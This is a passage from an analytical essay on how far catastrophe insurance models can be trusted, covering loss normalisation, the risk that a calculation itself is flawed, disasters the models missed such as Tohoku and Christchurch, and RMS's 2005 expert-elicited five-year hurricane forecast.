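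They took the idea from weather forecasting. In the 1880s, a forecaster who predicted each day whether there would be a tornado was right 96.6% of the time. Predicting "no tornado" every day would have been right 98.2% of the time. In the same way, a catastrophe model shows skill only if it predicts losses better than a simple adjustment of past ones. Their basic formula is:

normalised loss = original loss × inflation × growth in wealth per person × growth in local population

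The 1938 New England hurricane caused $306 million of damage. Between 1938 and 1995, prices rose by a factor of 11.75, real wealth per person by 2.224 and the population of the affected coastal counties by 2.08. Multiplying the damage by these three factors gives a normalised 1995 loss of about $16.6 billion.

Pielke and colleagues illustrated the skill test with an imaginary insurer. The baseline estimate, based on past storms, is that a hurricane will cost the insurer $100 million, and the actual loss is $150 million. A model that predicted $175 million has shown skill because its error is smaller than the baseline's. A prediction of $200 million shows no skill because its error is as large as the baseline's, and a prediction of $50 million is worse than the baseline.

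They also made a comparison with a real model from AIR, which estimated what past hurricanes would have cost insurers if they had struck in 1998. For storms from 1952 to 1995, these insured losses came to 56% of the normalised total losses. Insurers had actually covered about 50% of total losses in recent storms, so AIR's estimates were about 12% higher than this rough baseline implied. This is encouraging about the model's overall damage estimates but, like AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, it doesn't test the event rates. It also doesn't show whether the model would have predicted a new loss better than the baseline.

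Normalised losses are only as reliable as the original damage figures, which are often poor. According to Muller and colleagues, estimates from before 1980 mixed information from the Red Cross, insurers, government and the press. Collins and Lowe describe two estimates of insured losses from the same seven hurricanes in the 1980s, one about 50% higher than the other. Even for Hurricane Katrina, researchers have used both $82 billion and $125 billion as the original loss.

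Normalisation then magnifies any error. *Normalized hurricane damage in the continental United States 1900–2017* (Weinkle, Landsea and colleagues, 2018) gives an estimate of $105 million for the damage caused by the Great Miami Hurricane of 1926. One of the paper's two methods converts this to $208 billion, almost 2,000 times as much, so a $10 million error in the 1926 figure would become an error of about $20 billion.

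Normalized losses also depend on how growth is measured. Muller and colleagues put Katrina at $234 billion and Great Miami at $178 billion using housing units, but at $226 billion and $207 billion using population. *Normalized Continental US Tropical Cyclone Damage Estimates From 1900–2023* (Mooney, Muller and colleagues, 2026) refined the method and found that Great Miami was the costlier storm. The largest loss since 1900, when used to check a tail estimate, can therefore change by tens of billions of dollars depending on the method.

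These methods also assume that today's houses are as easy to damage as those of the 1920s, although Florida now has strict building codes. Mooney (2025), in *Implementing Vulnerability into Historic Hurricane Economic Loss Normalizations from 1900-2023*, adjusted the losses from 23 Florida storms for better construction and got significantly lower figures for the older storms. A model could therefore estimate lower losses than the usual normalised record and still be right.

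Researchers also disagree about whether normalised losses are rising. Weinkle and colleagues found no trend. Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024), in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, found a rise of about 1% a year, enough to more than triple losses over the period. They objected that the earlier dataset included normalised losses for 39 storms that had no original damage figure. *Reply to Pielke (2025)* repeats their analysis with that dataset and finds a rise of 0.6% a year, which is not statistically significant. Muller and colleagues consider the old figures too inconsistent to fit a trend, which seems the safest reading. But if losses are rising, the average for the past century would underestimate next year's expected loss, even if it were measured perfectly.

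The supply of new data is also less secure than it was. Muller and colleagues took their damage figures since 1980 from a centre at NOAA. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) notes that NOAA retired the centre's database of billion-dollar disasters in 2025. The old records remain in NOAA's archive.

Other countries and perils often have even less data. For German windstorms, *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) compares simulated industry losses with those from 20 storms between 1999 and 2020. Even 22 years without the event in question would rule out only annual rates above about 13%. The paper also gives confidence bounds for its simulations, but cautions that they apply only if the chosen model is correct.

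### The chance that the calculation is wrong

That condition applies to every modelled probability, and it matters most when the probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this argument about risks that could kill billions of people. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A risk calculation gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is:

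P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, with 0.99 in a million from the possibility that the argument is sound and 10 in a million from the possibility that it is flawed. If a refined calculation gave one in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

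Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on it. Experts can also calculate correctly from a model that leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

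Ord and colleagues applied their argument to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A safety argument for an earlier accelerator in New York had already been found to contain a flaw. An analysis behind its safety report used about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

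Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument after the accelerator had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions, but if it had not, nobody would be here to observe that. They put the corrected risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the claim that experts miss flaws, but it also shows that a flaw in a safety argument does not always mean the danger is greater.

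Physicists defended the newer collider with several layers of argument. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have proved harmless. If they could lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach because a later argument can still hold if an earlier one fails.

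They still thought the safety report should not settle the question. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability that the report is flawed and the collider causes a catastrophe could then be no more than about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for assuming a figure that low without further argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10^−40, far smaller than any plausible chance of a mistake in the physics.

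The chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are guesses, so nobody should treat 11 in a million as a measurement. In the one-in-a-million example, suppose the chance of a flaw could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and the risk given a flaw anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The total then ranges from just over one in a million to about one in a thousand.

But ignoring the possibility that the argument is flawed is also a guess, and a less plausible one, because it assumes that a flaw would add no risk. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of a flaw can keep the one-in-a-million figure roughly unchanged only if they believe the risk is well below one in 10,000 even if the argument fails. There may be good reasons to believe that, but the original calculation doesn't provide them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people managing risks often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities,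 because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to make the guesses openly, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

Doubt about a calculation doesn't always raise a small probability. For example, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that a lottery player who suspects the draw is rigged has no reason to think it was rigged in their favour, so their chance of winning stays tiny.

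The argument also matters less for an insurer's 1-in-200-year loss. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is seriously wrong, in which case the true exceedance probability is 1% instead of 0.5%. The overall probability is then 0.6%. If the true figure in that case were 0.25%, the overall probability would be 0.45%. The insurer should still care about the error, but it doesn't overwhelm the estimate as it can when the calculated risk is one in a billion.

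### When a result applies outside the model

Ord and colleagues advise checking a model against smaller, more common disasters, but this leaves open how far a good result justifies trusting the model's estimates of the rarest losses. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) offers a way to decide. "Model-land" is the paper's name for a world where people judge simulations against other simulations and treat the model as perfect.

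"Escape from Model-Land" separates "weather-like" tasks, in which forecasters can compare many predictions with outcomes, from "climate-like" tasks, in which they can't. In a weather-like task, repeated tests on new data show when a model works and when it fails. Estimating the damage from a hurricane that has just made landfall is fairly close to weather-like. Estimating the 1-in-200-year loss is climate-like, because a vendor will replace the model many times before enough outcomes arrive to test it.

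For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend that experts state how far they expect reality to depart from the model. They cite the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, which gave a range containing 90% of climate models' results for global temperature in 2100. The panel judged that the actual temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range, which raised the chance of a result outside it from 10% to about a third.

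A hurricane vendor could publish a similar judgement about its 1-in-100-year loss, which would give insurers more information than a range calculated as if the event rates were right. But the records are too short to test either the model or the experts' judgement about such rare losses. Experts can at least be tested on more common events, and they can allow for errors that the model leaves out.

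Clark defended her first simulation partly by arguing that insurers had no good alternative. Thompson and Smith argue that the best available model may still not be good enough for a particular decision. An insurer has to hold some amount of capital, so it can't wait for a better model, but it can hold more than the model's results imply or insure less property in one area.

Experts also have to consider what Thompson and Smith call a "Big Surprise", an important event that the model cannot simulate, so running more simulations will not reveal its probability. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, central banks used economic models with no financial sector, so their simulations may well have been unable to produce a banking collapse.

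## Events and damage that the models left out

Five disasters between 2005 and 2012 surprised catastrophe modellers, and each exposed a different gap in their models. The gaps included an earthquake that scientists had thought impossible and the failure of levees that modellers had assumed would hold.

### An earthquake larger than any in the event set

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan, and sent a tsunami over the sea walls. Tabucchi and Grossi (2012), both of RMS, report in *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response* that the firm had assumed a maximum of magnitude 8.3 on that stretch of the seabed. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 11 times as much energy. AIR Worldwide, another vendor, acknowledges in *Unexpected Impacts Across Multiple Lines of Business* (2016) that no widely available model had included such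 an earthquake or explicitly captured losses from an accompanying tsunami.

RMS had started from the Japanese government's hazard maps, as its *The Earthquakes That Changed Everything* explains. The maps focused on the magnitude 7 and 8 earthquakes of roughly the previous 450 years, although geological evidence suggests that larger ones had struck earlier, including one in 869. Robert Muir-Wood, RMS's chief research officer, told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that concern about tsunamis had centred on Tokyo Bay, where people did not expect a serious one.

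After the earthquake, vendors had to estimate the loss with models that contained nothing like it. Two days later, AIR had simulated dozens of possible ruptures and estimated insured losses of $15–35 billion (AIR Worldwide, 2011), excluding the tsunami. Within two weeks, AIR had included the tsunami and narrowed the range to $20–30 billion. The midpoint stayed at $25 billion only because AIR cut its estimate for shaking and fire to $11–21 billion while adding $8–9.7 billion for the tsunami, according to Canadian Underwriter (2011).

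RMS took a month and estimated $21–34 billion, including life insurance. Tabucchi and Grossi considered this a relative success a year later, but the total concealed large errors in its parts:

| Type of insurance | RMS estimate, April 2011 (¥ billion) | Reported losses, April 2012 (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, excluding the government's share | 330–460 | 670 |
| Co-operatives | 540–710 | 890 |
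| Life | 250–670 | 201 |
| Sum of the three | 1,120–1,840 | 1,761 |

All three losses fell outside their ranges, yet their sum fell inside. RMS had underestimated the property claims and overestimated the life insurance claims.

In July 2011, Japan's financial regulator put the insured loss at about ¥2.7 trillion (Yokota, Kawakami and Horie, 2013, *2011 Thai Floods*). At the exchange rate on the day of the earthquake, that is about $32 billion, which is inside RMS's range, slightly above AIR's revised range, and well above EQECAT's estimate of $12–25 billion. The comparison is rough, because the regulator may have treated the government's share of home insurance differently.

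Artemis' *RMS updates Japan earthquake model with lessons from Tohoku* reports that RMS then added larger earthquakes and new seismic sources to its event set. RMS later built a model that gives probabilities for tsunamis. AIR added tsunami losses too. It also raised its damage estimates for wooden houses, which make up most Japanese homes, after claims showed they were more vulnerable than it had thought (Carrier Management, 2013).

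AIR also began supplying "extreme disaster scenarios", plausible events with no probability attached. One is an earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off southern Japan, that would cost insurers ¥25 trillion, about nine times the regulator's figure for Tohoku. An insurer can use the scenario to check whether it would survive, but not to calculate its 1-in-200-year loss.

### Liquefaction in Christchurch

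Christchurch, New Zealand, stands on river sediment with groundwater close to the surface. Strong shaking can make such soil behave like a liquid, a process called liquefaction, and buildings with shallow foundations then sink and tilt. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck west of the city in September 2010, and a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck almost directly beneath it in February 2011. RMS attributes 30–40% of the losses to liquefaction.

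RMS's model included liquefaction but understated how severe it could be. RMS's *The Liquefaction Model* (2019) explains that the old method used the general soil type and the strength of the shaking. It did not account for groundwater depth or link damage to how far the ground moved. It therefore estimated slight damage across a wide area, whereas some streets in Christchurch had severe damage and others nearby had none.

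How a model distributes liquefaction damage among houses matters a great deal to private insurers, because New Zealand's state Earthquake Commission covered the first NZ$100,000 of damage to a home. Suppose liquefaction does NZ$6 million of damage in a suburb of 100 houses. If the model spreads the damage evenly, each house has NZ$60,000 of damage and the commission pays for all of it. If the damage instead falls on 15 houses at NZ$400,000 each, the commission pays NZ$1.5 million and private insurers pay NZ$4.5 million. A model could therefore predict the total damage exactly and still wrongly predict that private insurers would have no claims to pay.

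AIR's first estimates were NZ$2.7–6.0 billion for the September earthquake (AIR Worldwide, 2010) and NZ$5–11.5 billion for the February one (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). RMS's estimate for September was lower, at NZ$2.1–3.5 billion. *Funding and reserving Canterbury earthquake insurance claims* (Cole, 2021), a study for New Zealand's central bank, puts the cost of the whole series of earthquakes at about NZ$38 billion. AIR's two upper figures add up to less than half of that, although the final cost also includes damage from later aftershocks.

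The vendors' models were not the only cause of the gap. Insurers had claims to work from in 2011, and their own estimates that year were still only about half of the eventual cost. Of the 20 insurers Cole studied, eight had claims from the February earthquake that exceeded their reinsurance, and ten did not have enough reinsurance and capital to pay all their claims. One went into liquidation with 42% of its claims unfunded.

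The event sets were also flawed. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Advanced Loss Modification* acknowledges that the historical data in its model gave no indication of either earthquake. Modellers often remove aftershocks from the record before they estimate event rates, and treat the remaining earthquakes as independent. But in Christchurch, the February earthquake brought down buildings that the September one had weakened. Artemis' *New Zealand earthquake insured loss estimates rising* reports EQECAT's estimate that the February earthquake would have cost $1.5–4 billion if the earlier one had not happened. This estimate was of limited use to insurers of buildings that were already damaged.

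RMS spent several years studying soil samples and claims from Christchurch. Its 2016 model calculates how far the ground will move and uses that to estimate the damage. RMS reports that the new model matches the total loss and puts the damage in the right places, but this is a weak test because RMS used the Christchurch claims to improve the model.

Simpler methods of predicting liquefaction may not work well elsewhere. In *Evaluating simplified methods for liquefaction assessment for loss estimation*, Kongar, Rossetto and Giovinazzi (2017) tested 11 models on the two earthquakes. The best one identified 78% of the sites where liquefaction occurred, but it needed soil measurements that insurers may not have. Models based on HAZUS, an American method often used where no local model exists, missed 87% of those sites.

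### Flooded factories in Thailand

Vendors could run a model after the earthquakes. But when floods hit Thailand between July and December 2011, no major vendor had a model of flood risk there, according to Yokota and colleagues, who worked for Japanese insurers. This left no modelled loss to compare with the insurance industry's eventual loss, which an early estimate put at $15–20 billion (Insurance Journal).

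The rain that caused the flooding in Thailand was only about a 1-in-50-year event. But a levee on the Chao Phraya river collapsed, and the water drained slowly because the land around Bangkok is so flat. It flooded seven industrial parks and more than 800 factories. Thailand made 43% of the world's hard disk drives at the time, and the shortage of parts also cut production in other countries.

Five Japanese insurers paid $4.2 billion in net claims for the floods, more than twice what they paid on commercial policies after Tohoku. Some of their policies covered a manufacturer's lost income when a supplier had to close. The insurers had trouble working out where those suppliers were and how much was at stake, a problem that a flood model would not have solved.

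Vendors probably had not built a model because there was little demand for one. According to Asia Insurance Review, the industry had not classed Thailand as prone to catastrophes, and reinsurers reclassified it after the floods. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Traps Hiding in Catastrophe Models* counts Thailand and New Zealand among the "cold spots" that vendors tend to overlook while they concentrate on places such as Florida and Japan. Yokota and colleagues recommended that insurers name the suppliers they cover, limit the amount of that cover, and survey sites themselves where no model exists.

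### Katrina's levees and Sandy's basements

Vendors have the most experience with hurricanes on the American coast, but their models still missed much of the cost of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Superstorm Sandy in 2012.

Katrina's losses in New Orleans far exceeded expectations because the models did not account for levee failure, according to BRINK's *How To Avoid a Catastrophe Model Failure*. PropertyCasualty360's *NZ Rocked by Second Quake in 6 Months* (2011) puts Katrina's insured loss at more than $71 billion, while Milliman's figure is $87 billion. After Katrina, modellers began using the term "Super Cat" for a disaster in which secondary consequences, such as failed flood defences, evacuations and economic disruption, cause a significant part of the loss. Insurers can also end up paying for damage their policies exclude, because adjusters can't always separate wind damage from flood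 damage.

Hurricane Sandy pushed the sea into New York City, where it flooded underground garages and electrical equipment. The models treated storm surge as secondary to wind, and their event sets did not account for where this property was. Lloyd's (2014), the London insurance market, reports that about 20 centimetres of sea-level rise at the tip of Manhattan increased Sandy's surge losses in New York by 30%. A model that used old sea levels would have underestimated these losses even if it had included all the flooded property.

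The reinsurance broker JLT Re compared vendors' estimates with actual losses for major hurricanes from 2004 to 2017. It found that costs missing from the models made up a large share, and perhaps most, of the total loss from Katrina, Sandy and Hurricane Ike (2008), according to Artemis' *Risk models challenged in estimating complex hurricanes losses*. If the missing costs were half the total, a model that was right about everything it included would still have estimated only half the loss. Vendors have since recalibrated their models and added many of the missing perils.

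### Why first estimates tend to be too low

Within a week or two of a disaster, vendors usually release tools for estimating its losses. Guy Carpenter's *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?*, a three-part study from 2019, found more underestimates than overestimates. It supports this finding with a chart of AIR's and RMS's estimates for American hurricanes, but extends it to the rest of the world only as a general observation. JLT Re also found significant underestimates overall, although the models did relatively well on hurricanes that caused moderate losses.

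Missing perils explain some of the underestimates, but Guy Carpenter argues that other causes are more persistent. In the first two weeks after a disaster, measurements of wind or shaking are sparse and often conflict. Surveyors can't reach every site or enter every building, so they miss damage not visible from the street. Some vendors' tools also match the disaster to similar events in the event set, and the closest match may be quite different from what happened.

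Even careful measurements can change later. The National Hurricane Center classified Hurricane Michael as a Category 4 storm when it reached Florida in October 2018, then upgraded it to Category 5 six months later.

Poor measurements alone should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates. Hidden damage better explains the bias toward underestimates, because finding it can only raise the estimated loss. But a vendor that knows its surveys usually miss some damage can add an allowance for it. If its estimates stay too low for years, the vendor is at fault for not correcting them, even if its catastrophe model is sound.

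The 2017 hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria tested models that vendors had revised after Katrina, Ike and Sandy. JLT Re found that the models did not generally underestimate these storms, as they had tended to do before, but their accuracy was mixed. This is mildly encouraging, but three hurricanes in one season can't show whether the models had improved or vendors had just become more cautious.

### What a missed loss implies about the probabilities

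As with Hurricane Andrew, a vendor's estimate of a disaster's cost after it strikes is little evidence of how well the vendor had estimated its probability. After Tohoku, Guin claimed that AIR's model had done "extremely well" at assessing insured losses, although it had not allowed for a magnitude 9.0 earthquake (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). His claim about the losses is defensible, but it is generous because the first range of loss estimates left out the tsunami. An insurer that used the model before the earthquake was also relying on a probability of zero for an earthquake of that size.

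A single event is usually weak evidence about a rate, but it is enough to refute a rate of zero. Refuting a zero rate does not show that AIR's 1-in-200-year loss for Japan was too low, because a smaller earthquake closer to Tokyo, where there is more insured property, could have cost as much as Tohoku did, and the event set may have included enough of those. Guin made the related argument that the damage should not have surprised the industry.

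If the model gave the event a small probability instead of zero, the insurer has to decide whether it was unlucky or had a bad model. WTW's *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of model land* (2024) notes that an insurer that was very confident in its model would attribute the loss to bad luck. Suppose a vendor puts the annual chance of a loss at 0.1%, and the insurer believes the chance is 2% if the vendor is wrong. If the loss happens the next year, an insurer that was 99% confident in the vendor should still be 83% confident, while one that was 95% confident should be only 49% confident.

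Catastrophe models rank windstorms as northern Europe's largest source of losses, but many insurers have paid more for floods. In *Why Canadian insurers can't just trust their cat models*, Urosevic reports that the catastrophe specialist Jessica Turner asked whether the models are wrong or the last 20 years have had unusually little wind.

A missed loss counts against a model's earlier estimates if the cause of the miss also affects the model's simulated events. But a shortage of wind readings in the week after a hurricane doesn't affect those events. Guy Carpenter says that vendors reconstruct each past storm individually but generate simulated storms systematically, so an error in the reconstructions may not appear in the simulated storms.

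Leaving out levee failure lowers the estimated loss from every simulated storm that would have broken the levees. Even if the model has the rates of those storms exactly right, its estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss for an insurer in New Orleans could still be far too low.

### How much of the blame belongs to vendors

People remember the disasters that models missed, so five famous failures can't show how often models fail. Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) describes Andrew as an event that the models "got right", but a working party of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2006) described the modelled losses for Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California as inaccurate.

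JLT Re's study is better evidence because it also covered hurricanes that were not surprises, and it found that the vendors' models did well on moderate losses. Vendors have also overestimated risk, notably in their forecasts of hurricane frequency after 2005. But good results on moderate storms give a buyer little reason to trust a tail estimate, since the models did badly on some of the costliest storms.

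Vendors can also reply that they told users about some of the omissions. Guy Carpenter describes missing perils such as surge and landslides as "explicit omissions" that users correct for themselves. Verisk sells a tool for this and leaves users responsible for checking the results. This defence is fair where a buyer knew a model excluded tsunamis and did nothing about it. It is much weaker for Christchurch, where the model included liquefaction and a buyer had little reason to add more for it. A vendor also could not have warned buyers about a magnitude 9.0 earthquake that its own scientists thought impossible.

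Even a buyer who knows that a model omits something may have no good way to estimate the missing loss. Verisk's tool can raise the loss from a simulated earthquake by 5%, for example, but the user has to know that 5% is right. Verisk's *Modeling Insured Catastrophe Loss* (2025) mentions the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 and argues that insurers who embrace well-validated models can stop merely reacting to "unexpected" losses, but this can be true only of losses that the models include.

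The buyer is more clearly at fault when its exposure data are poor. Turner says that insurers rarely record what the contents of a building are worth, and calls this "a data problem", not a model problem. The Japanese insurers that did not know which Thai factories they depended on had the same problem. But vendors use their own exposure data to estimate losses for the whole industry. After RMS underestimated the claims from Japanese homes and co-operatives, its staff concluded that the firm needed to review its figures for how much property was insured.

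## How expert judgement set hurricane frequencies after 2005

After the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons, RMS, AIR and EQECAT each released a version of its American hurricane model that covered only the next five years. All three companies estimated much higher losses than the long-run average implied. RMS took its hurricane frequency from a meeting of four scientists. The five years covered by the models were quiet.

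Clark (2009), writing for the Society of Actuaries, put insurers' losses from those two seasons at more than $80 billion. Before those seasons, vendors had based their event rates on the average since 1900, which was 1.7 American landfalls a year. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) set out RMS's case for abandoning that average. Hurricanes seemed to come in quiet and busy phases, with 1.2 landfalls a year from 1970 to 1994 and 2.4 a year from 1995 to 2005. RMS chose a five-year forecast because most insurers' decisions concern no more than the next five years, and because that is long enough to average out El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific that tends to reduce the number of Atlantic hurricanes.

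### Four experts in Bermuda

RMS used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements when data are scarce. Geologists often use it for earthquakes, but it was rare in meteorology. Muir-Wood said in Institutional Investor's *RMS estimates 40% increase in modelled hurricane losses* that a five-year forecast "would be less credible if we said it on our own".

In October 2005, RMS met four hurricane researchers in Bermuda: Jim Elsner of Florida State University, Kerry Emanuel of MIT, Tom Knutson of NOAA and Mark Saunders of University College London. It asked them how many hurricanes would form in the Atlantic each year from 2006 to 2010, how many would reach the United States, how many would reach the Caribbean, and how long the current period of high hurricane activity would last. RMS supplied the storm record, a mediator and an analyst who ran calculations on request.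 It did not tell the experts how their estimated hurricane rates would translate into financial losses.

All four experts expected the busy phase to last at least another 10 to 15 years. To estimate how many hurricanes would form, they gave 90% of the weight to the average for 1995–2005 and 10% to the average since 1950. Their estimate was 3.9 major hurricanes (Category 3 or stronger) a year.

For landfalls, each expert gave the probability that the annual rate would exceed certain values, such as the long-run average and the average since 1995. RMS converted each expert's answers into an expected rate and averaged those rates. The result was 2.1 landfalls a year, including 0.9 by major hurricanes, compared with long-run averages of 1.7 and 0.66. The experts' estimates differed by only about 10% for all hurricanes and less than 5% for major ones. But their agreement is weak evidence that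 they were right, because they had all studied the same short record and discussed it together.

RMS checked the figure for major hurricanes with a second method. Since 1950, about 27% of major Atlantic hurricanes had struck the United States at that strength, and 27% of 3.9 is about one a year. Lonfat and colleagues took this as confirmation. But from 1995 to 2003, when the Atlantic was already busy, the share was only about 10%, which would give about 0.4 major landfalls a year, below the long-run average. The case for a higher landfall rate therefore depended heavily on 2004 and 2005, the two seasons that had prompted the meeting.

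### From a landfall rate to 40% higher losses

The experts did not decide where the extra hurricanes would strike. Elsner thought this question was critical because his research suggested that storms were due to shift north towards the Carolinas. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, St. John's 2010 investigation for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune, reports that Elsner tried to raise it, but RMS's facilitator said there was no time because people had planes to catch.

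RMS settled the question afterwards. Its model sorts storms by where they form, and RMS raised the rates of some types more than others. Lonfat and colleagues report the largest increases in landfall rates for Georgia, the Carolinas and Florida's east coast. St. John's criticism that RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida, contrary to Elsner's research, is therefore not quite fair.

The new rates raised modelled average annual losses by 40% across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, and by 25–30% in the Mid-Atlantic and Northeast, according to Claims Journal (2006). The Northeast's losses rose even though its own landfall rate changed little, because nearly two-thirds of its average loss comes from storms that hit southern states first.

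These increases are larger than the experts' rates alone can explain. Nationally, the rates rose by 35% for landfalls of major hurricanes and by about 20% for weaker ones. If RMS had applied those percentages evenly along the coast, average losses could have risen by no more than 35%. Clark put the actual increase at 40% nationally and close to 50% in the Gulf, Florida and the Southeast. The increase beyond 35% must have come from RMS's own choices about which storms to make more frequent.

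For losses with return periods of 50 to 100 years, the increase was generally 15–25%. Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) reports that the same software update also changed damage estimates and demand surge. An insurer whose modelled losses jumped therefore could not attribute the whole change to the scientists in Bermuda.

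### The $82 billion gap

In a confidential presentation, RMS had calculated that its new five-year model raised the expected cost of a major American hurricane by $55 billion. The rating agency A.M. Best had announced in December 2005 that it would test whether insurers could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row, as calculated by that model. St. John reported that RMS's change had left insurers $82 billion short of the money they needed to pass this test.

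The $82 billion was therefore extra capital, not extra losses or premiums, and it depended on A.M. Best's decision to require enough capital for two such hurricanes. St. John acknowledged that Florida homeowners would have paid more after Katrina even without the new model. But the model clearly affected prices. By January 2006, months before its release, at least half a dozen reinsurers were using the new numbers in their contracts.

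Florida's regulators were less willing to accept it. Their reviewers questioned how RMS had picked its experts and why it had invited so few. RMS withdrew the five-year version in May 2007 and resubmitted its model with long-run rates, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007). Reinsurers did not need the state's approval, so they could keep using the five-year rates.

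### The experts' objections and RMS's reply

By 2010, two of the four original experts no longer supported their estimates. Elsner said "we were just winging it". Emanuel had come to doubt any five-year prediction of major hurricanes. Knutson said he would give the same assessment again.

RMS held further meetings with larger panels and changed the method. In 2008 it gave each of seven experts 30 tiddlywinks to divide among 39 statistical models according to how much weight they thought each model deserved. One of them was Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who already opposed five-year forecasts. He believed that the 39 models were biased upwards and that RMS had strongly discouraged the panel from choosing the long-run average.

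Pielke later ranked the models with a random number generator and got nearly the same forecast as the panel. "A group of monkeys would have arrived at the exact same results," he wrote in *82 billion prediction* (2010). One would expect this, because when people spread their weights over many models, the result stays close to the models' average. The forecast therefore depends mostly on which models RMS put on the list. Pielke's experiment shows that the panel added little, though the forecast could still have been right.

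The 2008 meeting lowered the rate of major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8 a year, a drop of about 11%. St. John described this as a drop of a third in the risk of hurricanes, but only the increase over the long-run average shrank by roughly that much.

RMS's chief executive, Hemant Shah, replied to the newspaper in a letter reprinted in *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune* (Pielke, 2010). Shah wrote that the model gave a probabilistic forecast, so the number of hurricanes in any one period was one sample from a broad range. He said RMS had consulted 17 experts over the years, had kept them at a distance from the commercial implications, and had got consistent results even as the experts changed. He added that the same approach would have given below-average rates in the 1970s and 1980s, and that RMS gained nothing by overstating risk.

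Pielke answered that the results were consistent because RMS's method largely determined them. He also objected that RMS's paper had called the forecast a prediction and had not discussed its uncertainty. The paper did report how far the experts' estimates differed, but that range did not show how many hurricanes might make landfall. Shah's claim about incentives is hard to accept in full, since reinsurers could use higher estimates to justify higher prices and some had wanted a short-term model before Katrina. Their interest in the forecast is a reason to examine it closely, but it is not evidence about how many hurricanes to expect.

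### Clark's back-test

AIR and EQECAT followed RMS with five-year versions of their own. AIR's version, based on a forecast of sea surface temperatures, raised estimated average losses by 40%, and EQECAT's raised them by 35–37%. AIR Worldwide's *White Paper Cautions Against Over-reliance on Near-term View of Hurricane Risk* (2006) notes that Emanuel and Elsner had also reviewed AIR's method, so the vendors' agreement was less independent than it looked. AIR told insurers to use the new version only to see how sensitive their results were, and to keep relying on its standard model.

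Clark, AIR's founder, was still its chief executive when it gave that advice. By 2011 she was running KCC, a consultancy that criticised the vendors' models and promoted its own methods to insurers. KCC found that the five-year models implied insured losses for 2006–2010 of $60.4 billion (AIR), $68.2 billion (EQECAT) and $67.2 billion (RMS), while actual losses were $15.2 billion (PropertyCasualty360, 2011).

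The vendors had not published those totals. KCC calculated them by adding each vendor's percentage increase to a long-run average of $10 billion a year, according to Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*. KCC also allowed for later revisions, which lowered AIR's total most. AIR dropped its temperature forecast in 2007 and cut its increase from 40% to 16%. The original increase would have implied $70 billion over the five years.

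The same calculation gives $50 billion for the long-run average, more than three times the actual losses. The five-year models did worse, at about four to four and a half times the actual losses, but that does not show the long-run average was right.

A correct model will usually overestimate losses over a short period, because a few years with very high losses account for so much of the average. In *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*, Pielke put average annual hurricane damage since 1900 at $11.3 billion, after adjusting for growth, but median annual damage at $1.2 billion. In KCC's test, 2008 alone accounted for $13.3 billion of the $15.2 billion total. One direct hit on Miami could have brought that total close to the vendors' figures.

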